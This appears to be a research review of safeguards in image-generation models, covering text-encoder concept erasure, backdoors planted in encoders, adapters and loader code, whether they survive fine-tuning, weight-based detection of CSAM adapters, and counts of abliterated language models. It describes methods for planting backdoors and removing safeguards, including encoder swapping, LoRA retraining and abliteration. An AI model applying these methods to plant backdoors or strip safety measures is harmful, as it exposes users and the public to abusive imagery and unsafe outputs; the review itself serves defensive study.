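Risk is the probability that the image shows the erased concept, and D is how well the best classifier of a suitable kind can separate unsafe vectors from safe ones. If that classifier flags 30% of the unsafe vectors and 10% of the safe ones, D is 0.2, and the risk on unsafe prompts can be at most 20 percentage points higher than on safe prompts.

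On three sets of adversarial prompts, TEA cut the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.6% to 1.1%, while UCE cut it to 43.4% and ESD to 32.6%. Farashah and colleagues conclude that erasure in the text encoder is more robust to such attacks. However, attacks still succeeded 56.0% of the time against Safe-CLIP, which is also an encoder method.

#### Offensive words in images

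Newer image models can write legible text, including slurs and insults. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety checker catches only 27 to 46% of such images, depending on the model. To prevent these images, the researchers fine-tuned both CLIP encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and left out its third encoder, T5, altogether. They trained the CLIP encoders to give, for a prompt with an offensive word, the vector that the original encoders gave for the same prompt with a harmless word in its place.

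How well this worked depends on the measure. After training, the number of letters that differed from the requested word rose by about two for offensive words and by less than one for harmless words. But the overlap between requested and detected letters, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell more for harmless words (from 90 to 60) than for offensive words (from 92.6 to 69.1). The training may therefore have damaged the model's spelling in general.

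In the later, published version of the paper, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues abandoned training the encoder because it "consistently underperformed" and did not suit every model. They instead used LoRA on the few attention layers of the denoiser that render text. In a user study, people recognised 27% of the offensive words afterwards, down from 79%, and 55% of the harmless words, down from 83%.

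### Do encoder safeguards survive later changes?

Hu and colleagues tested SafeText against hostile prompts but not against later fine-tuning. The same is true of the main experiments in both versions of *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, although Kumar and colleagues present their method as suitable for open-weight models because it changes the weights. Farashah and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who modify the model and leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

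The closest evidence concerns AdvUnlearn, which also puts its safeguard in the text encoder. In the study that introduced ResAlign, full fine-tuning on images from DiffusionDB brought back most of the nudity that AdvUnlearn had removed. AdvUnlearn also scored very low on the SPQR benchmark after training that changed only the denoiser, though SPQR scores are hard to interpret. A new encoder may get around an edit in the denoiser, and if the SPQR scores are right, new training in the denoiser can also undermine a safeguard in the encoder.

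Replacing the encoder is even simpler. SafeText and TEA don't change the denoiser, so putting the original encoder back restores the unprotected model. This takes no training or harmful data, and the original encoder for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public. Farashah and colleagues show how easily encoders can be exchanged. They moved encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1 [dev] without further training, and the average attack success rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. A user can remove a safeguard of this kind by swapping the encoder again. Encoder safeguards therefore suit companies that run the model themselves and need protection from hostile prompts.

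#### Harmful training data

No published study appears to have fine-tuned only the text encoder with LoRA on harmful images and then measured the effect on erasure or the safety checker. He et al. come closest, but they used comic drawings and describe inconsistently which part of the model they trained.

The effect would probably depend on what the denoiser has already learned. In an erased model, training on explicit images would push the encoder toward the vectors that the edit missed, much as the search by Pham and colleagues found them. An adapter trained this way could well restore more nudity than one trained on Naruto drawings. If the developer had instead filtered the denoiser's training data, the denoiser would have learned much less about nudity for the encoder to bring out. Pham and colleagues' search worked significantly worse on concepts that were poorly represented in a model's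 training data. An encoder adapter changes the text input to the denoiser, but it can't teach the denoiser to draw something new. The Sprigatito experiment by Creţu and colleagues is consistent with this, since the U-Net learned the creature's appearance.

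## Backdoors in text encoders and adapters: do they survive fine-tuning?

A text encoder with a backdoor sends the denoiser the vectors of a different prompt from the one the user typed, but only when the typed prompt contains a trigger. An attacker can use this to produce unwanted images from innocent-looking prompts, while a developer can use it as a safeguard by making unsafe prompts the trigger and a harmless picture the output. Fine-tuning that removes a backdoor may therefore make the model safer or less safe, depending on what the backdoor was for.

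### Harmful and protective backdoors

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, introduced backdoors in the text encoders of image models. In their best-known example, the trigger is a Cyrillic "o" in place of the identical-looking Latin letter, and it makes Stable Diffusion draw the singer Rick Astley instead of boats on a lake. They leave the denoiser unchanged and train the encoder to give any prompt containing the trigger the vectors of a prompt the attacker chose, while keeping the original vectors for all other prompts. They mostly planted harmless pictures, but they warn that an attacker could plant pornography or violence. They add that the method can make an encoder forget words that lead to such images.

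*Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned that last idea into a safeguard. Its encoder responds to the unsafe meaning of a prompt instead of a particular character, and gives such prompts vectors close to those of "A photo of a cute cat". For example, a prompt about undressed people reading in a library produced an image of a cat in a library.

On the sexual prompts of I2P, a standard test set, Buster removed 92.1% of the nude images that NudeNet found in Stable Diffusion 1.4's output, compared with 88.6% for ESD. On prompts from the website 4chan, the figures were 100% and 42.9%, but that gap seems to be based on only about seven nude images from the unprotected model, since all the other methods' NudeNet scores on this set are multiples of one seventh.

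Buster also covered other kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm, and removed at least 91.2% of the unsafe images in each of I2P's seven categories. It did less well on a separate set of prompts it had not been trained on, where removal ranged from 78.8% for illegal activity to 97.0% for harassment. Against four attacks that search for wording that gets around a safeguard, it removed 92 to 96% of the unsafe images, while ESD removed 85 to 89%.

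Zhao and colleagues did not test Buster after further training. They assume an attacker who can switch off external filters and choose prompts but lacks the resources to fine-tune the model. That assumption is weak for an open-weight model because LoRA needs little computing power. As with SafeText and TEA, a user can also remove Buster without any training by restoring the original encoder.

### Which parts need to change

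Newer image models have several text encoders, so an attacker may have to alter more than one. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3, which has two CLIP encoders and a much larger T5 encoder. They first found the smallest set of encoders they could alter and still match the results of altering all three, then repeated each attack with LoRA adapters on that set.

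| Attacker's aim | Encoders that had to change | Success with adapters | Share of encoder parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole picture | All three | 99% | 0.20% |
| Replace one object | The larger CLIP encoder | 99% | 0.11% |
| Change the style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% | 0.14% |
| Change what the subjects are doing | Both CLIP encoders | 77% | 0.14% |

Adapters worked as well as full training of the same encoders. A clean encoder can partly counteract compromised ones. When T5 was clean, the attack that replaces the whole picture succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 98% when all three encoders were compromised. But replacing only T5 would still leave a user exposed to the other three attacks. The attack that changes actions succeeded only about three quarters of the time even with all three encoders compromised, perhaps because the denoiser also determines how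 the figures in a picture interact.

An adapter can also carry the entire backdoor while the base model stays frozen. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made adapters that perform a normal function, such as drawing cars, but produce a planted picture when the prompt contains an everyday phrase such as "cool car". With the phrase in the prompt, the planted picture appeared in 99.8% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. After ordinary LoRA training on the same mixture of images, it appeared in only about 5%. Lyu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the similarity between "car" and "cool car", which a small adapter has difficulty treating differently.

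They also planted unsafe images, including nudity, violence and gore, in adapters for artistic styles. The success rate ranged from 75% to 88%, depending on the style and the kind of content. This is a rare case of LoRA training on unsafe images, but they measured whether a trigger could call up those images, not whether an existing safeguard failed.

The adapters covered both the text encoder and the denoiser. The backdoor had a low success rate without the part of training that acts directly on the encoder's vectors, so the encoder is probably responsible for much of the effect. Switching off the encoder and denoiser parts of a finished adapter in turn would test this better.

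The backdoors also continued to work when the researchers attached four backdoored adapters at once, although their success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. The researchers did not fine-tune the model afterwards. Detaching the adapter removes the backdoor, but someone who downloads a model with the adapter already merged into its weights cannot detach it.

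### Side effects on ordinary prompts

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that encoder backdoors, which are meant to act only when triggered, also disturb ordinary prompts close in meaning to the planted output. They used the method of Struppek and colleagues to plant a black-and-white style in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Afterwards, the model could produce a colour picture for "a black and white photo of a cat", although the prompt contained no trigger.

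They measured the disturbance as

drift = 1 − cos(original vector, new vector)

which is 0 if the vector still points in the same direction. Average drift was 9.4 times as high for black-and-white prompts as for neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor linked to blurry photos and 1.5 for one linked to dogs. The images also matched black-and-white prompts significantly less well than before, while the dog backdoor had no significant average effect on how well images matched their prompts. Standard quality tests can miss this damage because few of their prompts mention the affected style.

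Chen and Zhu did not test Buster, but its published results suggest a similar drawback. When Zhao and colleagues classified ordinary photographs using CLIP's original image encoder, accuracy was 69.8% with the original text encoder and between 59.8% and 65.9% with Buster, depending on the kind of harm it targeted. The quality of images generated from everyday captions hardly changed. If the pattern Chen and Zhu found also holds for Buster, the prompts most at risk are harmless ones that resemble unsafe ones. Buster handled a few of these correctly, including a request for a poster that forbids nudity in a gym, but these examples are too few to rule out a wider problem.

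Chen and Zhu also argue that disabling a trigger would not repair the disturbance, because doing so barely changes the vectors of prompts without the trigger. They didn't measure this. They propose retraining the encoder to match a clean one, but a user who has a clean encoder can use that instead.

### Testing the trigger after more training

Struppek and colleagues thought that attackers need not worry about fine-tuning, because most users leave the text encoder unchanged. But Lyu and colleagues say that people who share adapters commonly train both the text encoder and the denoiser, so whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning matters more than it once seemed to.

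In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning only the text encoder damaged backdoors in the denoiser more than backdoors in the encoder, even though the denoiser's weights stayed the same. They tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five kinds of backdoor and fine-tuned the encoder on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The table shows how often the trigger still worked afterward.

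| Backdoor | Where it sits | Before | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 97.25% | 94.50% | 93.75% |
| IBA (their own) | Text encoder | 97.50% | 89.50% | 85.50% |
| Villan Diffusion | Adapter on the denoiser | 99.50% | 96.00% | 71.25% |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention in the denoiser | 75.75% | 34.75% | 12.25% |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 65.50% | 12.00% | 12.00% |

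Both encoder backdoors kept most of their strength, while two of the three denoiser backdoors lost more than four fifths of theirs. This is probably because a denoiser backdoor responds to particular prompt vectors. Once the encoder produces different vectors for the trigger, the trigger no longer activates the backdoor, even though the denoiser is unchanged. EvilEdit changes cross-attention weights in much the same way as UCE, so its large loss of strength is fairly direct evidence for the explanation suggested earlier of how a fine-tuned encoder could bypass UCE's safety edit.

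The encoder backdoors probably survived because nothing in the training contradicted them. Captions of everyday photographs contain no Cyrillic letters, so training on them gave the encoder no signal to change its response to Rickrolling's trigger. IBA's trigger is an unusual sentence structure. Ordinary captions are more likely to share parts of it, which might be why IBA weakened more than Rickrolling.

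These are only five backdoors, with different triggers and starting rates. Villan Diffusion shows that a backdoor in the denoiser doesn't always fade quickly. Zhang and colleagues also trained only the encoder, so their experiment doesn't show how training the denoiser would affect the same five models.

#### Training other parts of the model

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces BadT2I and reports that its planted output still appeared after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data. In a separate study, 100 steps of encoder training cut the trigger's success to 12%. The BadT2I fine-tuning probably changed the denoiser but not the encoder, which would have left the trigger's vector unchanged. The difference may also be partly due to the two studies measuring success differently.

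Zhai and colleagues then added the trigger to some of the harmless training captions. When they put it in the same position as in the original attack, the backdoor disappeared soon after training began. This training taught the model to ignore the trigger, which normal fine-tuning doesn't do because the trigger never appears in the captions. To use this method, the user has to know both the trigger and its position.

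Two studies compared how well backdoors survive LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmless data. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its trigger still worked more than 90% of the time after either method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted many backdoors in one model, using training that involves both the text encoder and the denoiser. Both methods gradually weakened these backdoors, but LoRA weakened them less. A user who trains an ordinary adapter on a compromised model should therefore expect the backdoor to remain.

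Later malicious training can do more damage to backdoors. Wang and colleagues planted one set of backdoors, then modified the same model with five other attack methods. The first set's success rate fell from 96.2% to 85.1% by an automated measure. When they planted other kinds first, including Rickrolling and EvilEdit, the success rates often fell much further. Separate attackers can evidently interfere with one another, but this is not much use as a defence.

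#### What harmful data would probably do

None of these persistence tests fine-tuned a backdoored model on unsafe images. The effect would probably depend on what the backdoor is for.

Suppose an attacker has backdoored a model so that a trigger makes it produce nudity, and someone later trains the model on explicit pictures with ordinary captions. The trigger might still work, but it would matter less, because the model would now produce nudity without it.

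A protective backdoor is much more vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Buster's triggers are unsafe prompts, and explicit training images would normally have unsafe captions. If the adapter covers the text encoder, each training example contradicts the link between unsafe prompts and cats. Similarly, Zhai and colleagues quickly removed a backdoor by adding its trigger to harmless captions. Harmful fine-tuning could well undo Buster just as quickly, but harmless fine-tuning might leave it largely intact, as it did Rickrolling, whose training method Buster adapts.

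If the adapter covers only the denoiser, Buster's encoder keeps mapping unsafe prompts to cat-like vectors. The denoiser would then learn to draw explicit images from those vectors, and requests for cats might start to produce nudity. This is only a prediction, but it would be easy to test, and the test would show whether an encoder safeguard can hold when the attacker trains only the denoiser.

### Backdoors in program code

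A model also needs code that specifies how to use its weights, and some developers distribute their own code with the model. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in this code. The altered code checks the prompt for a trigger and, if it finds one, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. They applied the method to the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, with nudity and violence as the planted content. In a separate test on models that answer questions about images, the trigger made the models refuse harmless requests at least 98.7% of the time.

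Briglia and colleagues correctly argue that ordinary fine-tuning can't change the trigger check, because the check has no trainable parameters. But fine-tuning might still weaken the backdoor's effect, because the added vector passes through later layers, and training can change how they respond to it. Measuring the planted output before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the effect remains.

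Fine-tuning is the wrong remedy for this kind of backdoor, because loading the same weights with trusted code removes the trigger check. A LoRA adapter that consists only of its A and B matrices can't contain such a backdoor, although someone could distribute an adapter together with malicious code.

### Can fine-tuning clean a compromised model?

He et al. suggest that fine-tuning could remove malicious edits, based on their results with edits that take effect whenever a prompt mentions the edited subject. They did not test backdoors that are activated by a hidden trigger.

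The persistence tests only partly support the suggestion. EvilEdit, the backdoor most similar to UCE's edits, lost most of its strength under encoder training, but Rickrolling hardly weakened. A user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know which kind it is, and can't check whether fine-tuning has removed it without knowing the trigger. Even if the attack's success rate falls to zero, the backdoor may return, as it did in the repaired language-model adapter after training on five poisoned examples.

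Replacing the suspect part is more reliable. Replacing the text encoder with a clean one removes a backdoor that is only in the encoder, and detaching an adapter removes one that is only in the adapter. Replacement is harder when the backdoor is in a denoiser that a third party has fine-tuned for a purpose the user values, because restoring the original weights also removes the useful training.

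## Observations of adapters shared online

Laboratory tests show that an adapter can weaken a safeguard, but not whether people make such adapters or what they use them for. Studies of model-sharing websites help answer both questions, but they miss whatever people keep private.

### What people share on CivitAI

CivitAI is a website where people share image models, adapters and the pictures they make with them. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used its public data interface to collect records of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models posted between late 2022 and December 2024. They used all the images from 2023 and 2024 to study trends over time. They used a sample of 40,636 images, spread evenly over the period, only to estimate the age and gender of the people shown.

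Of the models, 221,304 were adapters and 9,948 were complete models. Some of the adapters were textual inversions rather than LoRA adapters. A textual inversion adds a new word vector and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The share of images rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Many of these images may be fairly mild. CivitAI uses five levels loosely based on film ratings, and Wagner and Cetinic appear to count everything above the lowest, PG. Automated classifiers also tend to rate pictures of women as explicit too often, and women outnumbered men by about six to one in the sample. These errors would inflate the share in any month, but would explain the increase only if the classifiers or the proportion of women had changed a lot.

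CivitAI had labelled 33,804 adapters, or 15% of the total, as imitating a real person. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 different people among them, most often actors. Among the women, the second most common profession was pornographic performer. The study reports only the total number of these adapters, not how quickly it grew or how many people used them to make sexual images. CivitAI banned explicit pictures of real people from public view but could not control what users made after downloading an adapter.

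Some adapter files contain the captions of their training images, which are better evidence of harmful fine-tuning. Among the most downloaded models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Automated taggers produced many of the captions, so some tags will be wrong, and one sexual tag doesn't make a whole training set explicit. Even so, LoRA training on sexual images seems to be common, although few laboratory studies of erasure have tested it.

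### Did the adapter remove a safeguard?

We can't tell from an adapter's popularity which safeguard it removed, or whether the base model had one. In a small test, apparently with one picture per model, Wagner and Cetinic gave CivitAI's ten most downloaded complete models the prompt "woman", and most of the pictures showed a nude woman. A sexual adapter for a model like these has little to undo, and may only add a pose, a style or a particular person's face.

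If the base model has a safeguard, the adapter could have restored a suppressed ability or taught a missing one, as Creţu and colleagues did with a cartoon creature. To find out which, researchers would have to run the same prompts on the base model with and without the adapter. The surveys of public adapters did not do this.

### Which parts public adapters change

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. For 92% of the adapters, the files showed which kinds of layer they change:

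| Layers changed | Share of adapters |
|---|---|
| Attention and MLP or projection layers | 64.2% |
| MLP or projection layers only | 20.5% |
| Attention layers only | 13.1% |
| Combinations that include convolution layers | 2.2% |

Experiments that adapt only the attention matrices are therefore representative of only a small minority of public adapters. Most erasure studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, whereas 69% of the adapters were for FLUX models and 4% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The most common rank was 16 (47%), but about 22% of adapters had a rank of 32, 64 or 128. Alam and colleagues found that higher ranks did more damage, but they tested ranks only up to 16.

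Of the 13,224 adapters with detailed training records, 49.5% included training of the text encoder. This share is surprisingly high, because Struppek and colleagues had assumed that most users do not train the encoder. Experiments on the text encoder are therefore relevant to how people use LoRA. All of these adapters were made with the same software, however, and the share may differ with other software.

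The survey did not separate harmful adapters from harmless ones. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 public adapters for SDXL and found a median rank of 64 for sexual adapters and 32 for the others. Sexual adapters thus tend to have more capacity to change a model, but neither study shows which of the changed layers produce the unsafe images. Identifying them would require switching off parts of each adapter in turn.

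### Detecting harmful adapters from their weights

A platform could test an adapter by generating images with it, but this is slow, and for CSAM it is illegal in many places. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what an adapter was trained on from its weights alone.

Suppose an adapter has learned a single subject through a rank-1 change to one matrix:

ΔW = γwaᵀ

Here a is the input pattern, w is the output direction and γ is the strength. At higher ranks, an update combines several such pairs. Singular value decomposition separates them and ranks them by strength. The output direction of the strongest pair is u₁, the leading left singular vector. At rank one, u₁ is w scaled to length 1. If w is (3, 4), then u₁ is (0.6, 0.8), whether γ is 1 or 100.

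Because u₁ describes what the adapter adds to the image features, it should depend on the subject of the training images. Africa and colleagues computed u₁ for each cross-attention layer, joined the results into one vector and trained a simple classifier on it. They tested this on 957 adapters they had trained on harmless subjects in seven categories, such as birds, textures and faces. The classifier scored 0.976 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a related comparison, u₁ scored 0.979 and the matching input direction scored 0.822, so most of the information about the subject was on the output side.

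The researchers used the apparent age of synthetic faces as a legal stand-in for CSAM. The method distinguished adapters trained on faces of children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993. When they applied an age classifier to 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects, it did not confidently assign any to an age group.

The score fell to 0.83 when the adapters produced the chosen age only in response to a trigger word, as in a backdoor. It was still 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths. Chance on this measure is 0.5, not the 0.33 that Africa and colleagues use, so the result for youths is fairly weak.

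Accuracy on public adapters would probably also be lower. A classifier for bird adapters scored 0.957 when its training data included both of the study's bird collections, but 0.77 or 0.85 when tested on birds from a collection left out of training, so it had evidently learned something about the collections as well as about birds. The researchers also did not test adapters on the text encoder, adapters with several subjects, or sexual material.

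#### Earlier work on a larger dataset

Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, published 100,000 rank-1 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on photographs of 264 kinds of object, and ran tests on up to 50,000 of them. In one test on a smaller set, the weights for a single cross-attention layer were enough to identify which of ten broad classes an adapter belonged to, with up to 97% accuracy. Most self-attention layers gave results near the 10% expected by chance. The subject was therefore easiest to identify from cross-attention weights, but the test can't show which parts of the model public adapters change, because Duszenko and Bielak adapted only the query and value matrices in the denoiser's attention layers.

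They also trained 160 adapters, half on sexually explicit images and half on harmless ones, and a classifier told the two groups apart with 98.1% accuracy. That figure is probably too high. Each test used only about 32 adapters, and the researchers appear to have picked the best layer by its test results. The explicit images were also anime and manga drawings, while the harmless ones were photographs, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell drawings from photographs.

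#### Tests on real harmful adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested detection on real CSAM adapters, which remained with organisations authorised to hold them. Their method attaches an adapter to its base model, feeds in random noise and records the denoiser's internal activations without producing an image. A classifier then compares these activations with those from known adapters.

The detection method identified all 126 CSAM adapters across three base models. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary, non-sexual adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.2% of those for FLUX. The sample is small, with only 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the researchers warn against expecting near-perfect detection in practice. Even a 1% error rate would produce 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless uploads, so people would still have to review the results.

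They also found that a classifier trained on compressed raw weights used the size of the weight changes as a shortcut, because sexual adapters on CivitAI tended to make larger changes. When the researchers rescaled every layer's change to the same size, the classifier's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the activation method's score did not fall. Rescaling doesn't affect u₁ either, since u₁ doesn't depend on size. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers needed separate measurements from the text encoder to detect adapters that changed only the encoder, so a platform that examines only the denoiser could miss these adapters.

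### Language models with refusals removed

People also publish language models that no longer refuse harmful requests, mostly on Hugging Face, a general site for sharing models. Two academic studies, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, have counted these models, as has a survey by the company 10a Labs, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The two latest counts come from journalists.

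| Source | Latest data | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) | March 2025 | "Uncensored" models among more than 700,000 | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) | October 2025 | Model pages found through keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original modified models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of modified models | 8,164 |
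| WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) | May 2026 | "Abliterated" models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* | July 2026 | Models with tags for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |

The totals can't be read as a trend because the definitions differ. The keywords in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included "roleplay", for example, which also describes models with their refusals intact. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the pages and did not have people check the results. Counts that use one method over time are more informative, and they show rapid growth. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, new uncensored models rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

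*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. These tests are better evidence of compliance than a model's label. Download figures are weaker evidence of use, because one person may download the same model many times, and someone with a copy can run it indefinitely without being counted again.

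Most of these models are also weak evidence about LoRA. Abliteration finds a direction associated with refusal in the model's activations and edits the weights to suppress it, without training on harmful answers. An automated abliteration tool appeared in November 2025 and accounted for 54% of new original models in early 2026, according to 10a Labs. Over the same period, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338. Other people used fine-tuning, including LoRA, or merged several models. 10a Labs found no sign of the method used for 21% of the originals, so the number made with LoRA is unknown.

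10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended one of the models, and classified 25% as openly malicious, such as tools for fraud or malware. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

### How platforms and developers responded

CivitAI later banned all content depicting real people, presenting the ban mainly as regulatory compliance. Wagner and Cetinic cite reports that about 5,000 of the affected models then reappeared on Hugging Face, even though its rules prohibit sexual material made without the subject's consent. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that CivitAI also uses a form of concept erasure in its own online image generator to prevent CSAM. This doesn't affect adapters people download.

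Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* as unsuitable for some audiences. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. 10a Labs argue that removing original models achieves little because other users have already copied them, an average of 2.4 times each. They suggest that acting against the accounts that make the copies would be more effective, since three accounts produced 52% of them. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs say that copies of its models survive elsewhere but don't report how many.

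A developer's licence can prohibit removing a model's safeguards. Google's terms for its Gemma models forbid attempts to circumvent safety filters, so *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) did not release its modified versions of one Gemma model. Other people had already published versions of that model with refusals removed, and the study found such versions for nine of the ten base models it examined.
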